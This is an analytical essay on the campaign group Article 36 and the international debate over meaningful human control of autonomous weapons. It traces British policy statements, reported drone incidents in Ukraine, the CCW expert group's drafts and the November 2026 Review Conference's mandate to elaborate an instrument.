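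Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, distinguished whether machines can do this job from whether they should. Arkin's case depends on machines doing it well. The opposing arguments about misidentification and bias also depend on performance, and would lose much of their force if the software became good enough. Recognising surrender is a harder test because it takes some understanding of people as well as a good camera. Still, a machine that recognised surrender more reliably than tired infantrymen would seriously weaken the case for a ban.

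The dignity objection does not depend on how well the weapons perform, and the danger of misuse grows as they improve. A weapon that could reliably pick out people of one sex or ethnic group would be very useful to a government that wanted to massacre them.

Campaigners cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent, as Stop Killer Robots does in its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022). States banned those mines because of their indiscriminate effects, as the ICRC noted in March 2026, so the treaty mainly supports banning weapons that cannot tell people apart. The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent for the moral objection to autonomous weapons, because states adopted it before the lasers were widely used and for reasons other than indiscriminate effects.

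Article 36 can still use arguments other than dignity, because there is little public evidence that any weapon can reliably recognise a surrendering soldier in battle. If such evidence emerges, Article 36 will find it much harder to persuade governments that care more about the number of deaths than about how people die.

### The rules applied to Ukraine

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that five Russian soldiers died near Dobropillya when Ukrainian operators attacked them with three aerial drones and two armed ground vehicles. Article 36's proposed treaty would not cover this attack because people controlled the machines, so they were not autonomous weapons.

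The report of an autonomous attack near Bakhmut comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke to *New Scientist*. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) retells his account of a single trial in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, designed to find and attack any target in a chosen area. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Toggweiler, on the Swiss site Watson, dates the test to two years earlier and adds that it destroyed a lorry.

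*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the deaths as established, but the German headline of ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) says only that AI is reported to have killed soldiers. That caution is justified because the story relies on the account of a manufacturer, who inferred the cause of death from what the pilots saw afterwards.

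If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the ban on targeting people would have prohibited the trial, but the other rules might not have. The drones had a set area and limited battery life, and if no civilians were left there, a commander could claim to have evaluated the context. But Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area that "we know everything will be dead", which would include a soldier trying to surrender.

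The other case is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which *The New York Times* reported on 24 August. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's summary, the crew had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. It carried an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

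The ban on targeting people would not have applied, because the drone was targeting tanks of gas. The crew would still have had to find out who was near the petrol station and how well the drone could avoid buildings. The drone may not have been an autonomous weapon in Article 36's sense. That depends on who chose the specific target, and the missing radio link does not settle it. The drone was autonomous if it could attack any tanks that matched a profile, but closer to a guided missile if the crew chose those particular tanks and the computer only steered.

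Castellanos-Jankiewicz also worries that when jamming cuts the link to a drone, investigators may be unable to establish what it detected, and prosecutors will struggle to prove that anyone intended the deaths it caused. He wants enforceable duties on states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. Article 36's limits on area and duration would make it easier to judge what a crew should have known before launch, but they would not supply the missing evidence, and the group's 2024 submission proposes no liability for manufacturers.

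## How far has Article 36 moved the British government and the UN talks?

Article 36 has changed governments' vocabulary more than their obligations. British ministers promised human control in 2013 but had still not specified how much in their 2022 policy. In Geneva, the CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 that autonomous weapons need "control and human judgment". Two months later the convention's members could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

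### Britain's promise of human control

Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but pointed out that the Ministry of Defence's own guidance cast doubt on it. In Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, issued in 2011, the ministry described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, without human approval. It considered that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system had properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles.

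The ministry had described proportionality as difficult for a machine to "solve", and expected good enough software in less than 15 years. Article 36 called this a rather naive view of the law and replied that the rule has no definitive solution. It argued that the law has force because people who are free to break it keep choosing to obey it, and that hardly anyone would want to deploy a weapon with that freedom. It also complained that the government would not commit to telling Parliament before deploying an autonomous weapon.

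The Commons debated the subject on 17 June 2013. According to Hansard (2013), the official record of Parliament, the Labour MP Nia Griffith said that Britain had been the only state to oppose a moratorium at the UN Human Rights Council a few weeks earlier. Alistair Burt, the Foreign Office minister, repeated Astor's promise and said Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, but he refused to make this a formal moratorium. Griffith had suggested that robots might never be able to comply with humanitarian law. Burt said that they would not, so existing law should already prevent anyone from developing them. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that an attack without human authorisation could be lawful.

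Another Labour MP, Paul Flynn, asked how fully autonomous weapons would differ from a naval weapon already in service that worked automatically once someone had set its parameters. Burt answered that setting the parameters was the human element. By that standard, almost every weapon is under human control. Article 36 had already rejected Burt's answer in April.

Burt did accept the CCW as the right place for international talks. Brazil and France had already suggested it, so there is little reason to credit Article 36 with that decision.

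### From "control" to "involvement"

The government said in its 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. It also dropped an old definition that counted a system as fully autonomous only if it could understand "higher level command intent". British campaigners welcomed this because the old definition had directed attention to machines that might never exist.

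They were much less happy with the new phrase, writing in the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New UK position on autonomous weapons* that it "could mean almost anything". The policy did not mention limits on area and duration, or whether users must understand a weapon's target profile, and it raised no particular concern about weapons that target people. "Involvement" is also weaker than the "control" that ministers had promised in 2013, because a person can be involved in an attack without being able to influence it.

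Moyes gave the House of Lords committee some of the missing detail in June 2023, when he compared missile defences with the HAROP drone. By September 2026 Britain was calling the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and asking for a new mandate with broad support, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The British delegate did not call for a treaty, but Austria, which spoke next, asked for a mandate to negotiate one.

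### How much of Article 36's thinking is in the rolling text?

Article 36 began sending briefings to diplomats in 2013, and its phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly among people who wanted new rules. Human Rights Watch adopted it, and in 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". When Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, began drafting possible elements of an instrument in 2024, he had to find wording that opponents of a treaty could also accept.

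The result was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" also appears in the British policy of 2022, though that does not show that Britain supplied the word. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that in September 2025 delegations were still debating what the term meant. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, answered part of that question with a list of measures, several of which resemble what Article 36 has asked for since 2013.

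| What Article 36 wants | The text of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users who understand the weapon | States should test the weapon and train its users so that they know its capabilities and limits |
| Limits on area and duration | States should limit both, along with the types of target and the number of engagements |
| A target profile that stays fixed after launch | The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for example through machine learning |
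| A potential for timely intervention | Users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable itself |
| Accountable people | States and individuals remain responsible, within a human chain of command |
| A new human judgement for each attack | No explicit rule |
| A ban on targeting people | No explicit ban, but states should restrict use to "military objects" |

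The text also contradicts Burt's 2013 answer, because under its wording a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Britain belongs to the group that provisionally accepted this wording, so on this point its position has moved towards Article 36's.

But almost all the measures in the table are things that states "should" do. The firm prohibitions mostly repeat existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. Article 36 wants users' duties to determine which weapons are illegal. Under the December text, a government that considers its own weapon lawful would have to give up very little.

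The line about "military objects" is only a recommendation, and its stated purpose is to protect civilians, although its wording might seem to rule out attacks on soldiers. The ICRC (2026) evidently did not think it was enough, because in August it asked states to add an explicit ban on weapons designed or used to target people directly.

### The American objection to "control"

The United States has preferred the word "judgment" since its 2012 directive, and in March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead of a standard of human control. "Control" suggests that somebody can still limit or stop a weapon after launching it, whereas a commander can exercise judgement and care before the launch and have no influence over the weapon afterwards.

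Israel explained the objection at length at the group's final session (31 August to 4 September). According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Israel's delegate said that the phrase "human judgment and control" suggested that a human must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. The delegate said people could instead exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings and mission planning. Israel added that control was a possible means of complying with humanitarian law, not a separate rule of it. Like the United States and South Korea, it regarded the list of measures as tools that states might use where appropriate.

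Ireland had proposed that humans keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore's delegate said this would be difficult in practice, because a person probably cannot intervene meaningfully when missiles are seconds away. Norway replied that the Irish wording did not demand constant control, but meant that whenever the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply its outcome to the weapon.

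Pakistan's delegate gave the best answer to the American proposal, saying that care is a standard of conduct while capacity is an ability to act. A commander might plan a long drone search carefully and still have no way to recall the drone if civilians arrive. Article 36 would call this a loss of control, but it might be legal under a rule that required only judgement and care.

### Where to put the word "human"

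In the group's last week, in den Bosch tried to satisfy the sceptics by proposing to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" described only "judgment". Thirteen years after Astor's promise, Britain supported the change, as did Israel. The British delegate argued that states control their forces and weapons in many ways, and that human mechanisms are only one part of this.

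Norway was very sceptical and said that "human judgment and control" had already been a major concession. Pakistan warned that the new word order could suggest that a machine might control itself. Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

The draft allowed this control to be direct or indirect, as long as people determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway objected that a decision before activation is not always enough, because the law requires constant care and circumstances change. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC derived this requirement from existing law, and it is close to what Article 36 means by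 control over "individual attacks".

The draft also no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked for it to be restored. Norway described it as a very practical safeguard, since a weapon restricted to a set number of strikes needs new authorisation before it continues. Of the measures under discussion, this limit came closest to Article 36's demand that a weapon not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

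On 3 September, in den Bosch also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues. The December version had told states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

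### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law of armed conflict. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording is looser. In a network, one sensor might find a target,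 another check it and a third device attack it, and these roles can change during an operation. It may therefore be impossible to settle in advance what counts as the weapon.

That suits Article 36, which has told states to think of autonomous weapons as processes instead of objects. It also creates a problem for weapons reviews. Sari points out that states might have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon just because it could feed data to one, and it is unclear whether they intended this.

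### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year before, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the convention's 128.

Two proposals for negotiations followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, also with a "draft protocol" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).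 On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words.

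One of those words was "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said that some countries had objected to it and that "elaborate" had replaced it. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he describes the decision as an agreement "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The word "protocol" was also removed. A protocol to the CCW binds the states that join it, but an "instrument" could also be a political declaration. The Associated Press confirmed in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had not committed to binding rules.

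States are due to produce an instrument of some kind by 2028, but any one of them can still block it. Thöni called the result a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it "could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Thöni expects the talks to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may regulate. That resembles Article 36's two-tier approach, but it could leave out any ban that goes beyond existing law, such as one on targeting people.

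### Would a treaty without the military powers be worth having?

Article 36 wants a forum that no single state can block, like those that produced the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. British campaigners complained in 2022 that the CCW was "deadlocked by its rules of procedure", and after the Review Conference some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Russia said in September that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. It has an obvious interest in a forum where it holds a veto, but the CCW also has the advantage of including the states that make these weapons.

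A treaty that Russia, the United States and Israel refused to join would cover few of the weapons that matter most. Article 36 argued in 2013 that a ban still stigmatises a weapon, which makes even states outside the treaty less likely to develop or use it. Changes in national law could also stop British companies from financing, developing or selling such weapons.

The second argument is more convincing because a government can enforce its own law. Stigma is less dependable. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Autonomous weapons may be even harder to stigmatise because they need so little specialised equipment. For example, the manufacturer of the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone cannot easily stop resellers from supplying it. A treaty outside the CCW would not have protected anyone in Zaporizhzhia, but it would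 be useful. It would probably do more to restrain the hundred or so states that already want one than the powers that do not, and some of those states buy weapons from those powers.

### How much of this is Article 36's doing?

Article 36's influence is easiest to see in others' use of the phrase "meaningful human control". On 18 November 2026, midway through the Review Conference, the ICRC urged states in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Bangladesh had earlier used similar language in the expert group.

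A government commits itself to very little by talking about human control, as Russia showed in September. Its delegate said human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. He also said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

Article 36's influence on the substance is harder to prove. In 2013 it drew attention to control over where and for how long a weapon's sensors operate, and the December 2025 text contains limits on both. But the ICRC told the expert group that such measures reflect what armed forces already do, so diplomats could have arrived at them without Article 36. The Pakistani delegate described setting the "target profile" as something only humans do. Moyes did much to develop that idea, but it is now common in the debate.

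Others did work that Article 36 could not have done alone. Human Rights Watch started the coalition and published the first detailed case against the weapons. The ICRC could speak about humanitarian law with an authority that no campaign group has. NGOs could comment on drafts but had no vote. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes in den Bosch's online consultation for observers in January 2026. Among the states, Brazil read out the statement of the 42, Ireland wrote the alternative paragraph on control, and Norway and Pakistan defended it.

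Astor made his promise before Article 36 published its April 2013 paper, so the paper cannot have caused it. Some evidence suggests that the paper helped MPs question the promise. In the June debate, Griffith quoted the same two statements by Astor that Article 36 had quoted, and like Article 36 she called them a positive basis that needed clarification. But she named the UN rapporteur's report as her main source and did not mention the group, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The British campaigners later said that parliamentarians and pressure from civil society had helped force the government to explain itself more fully in 2022. That is plausible, though the campaigners were judging their own work.

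The dispute over word order in September 2026 may be better evidence that the idea has some force, since neither Israel nor Norway would have spent so much time on the wording if they had thought it meaningless. Israel feared that "human judgment and control" would imply continuing supervision, and Norway feared that losing the phrase would weaken the human role.
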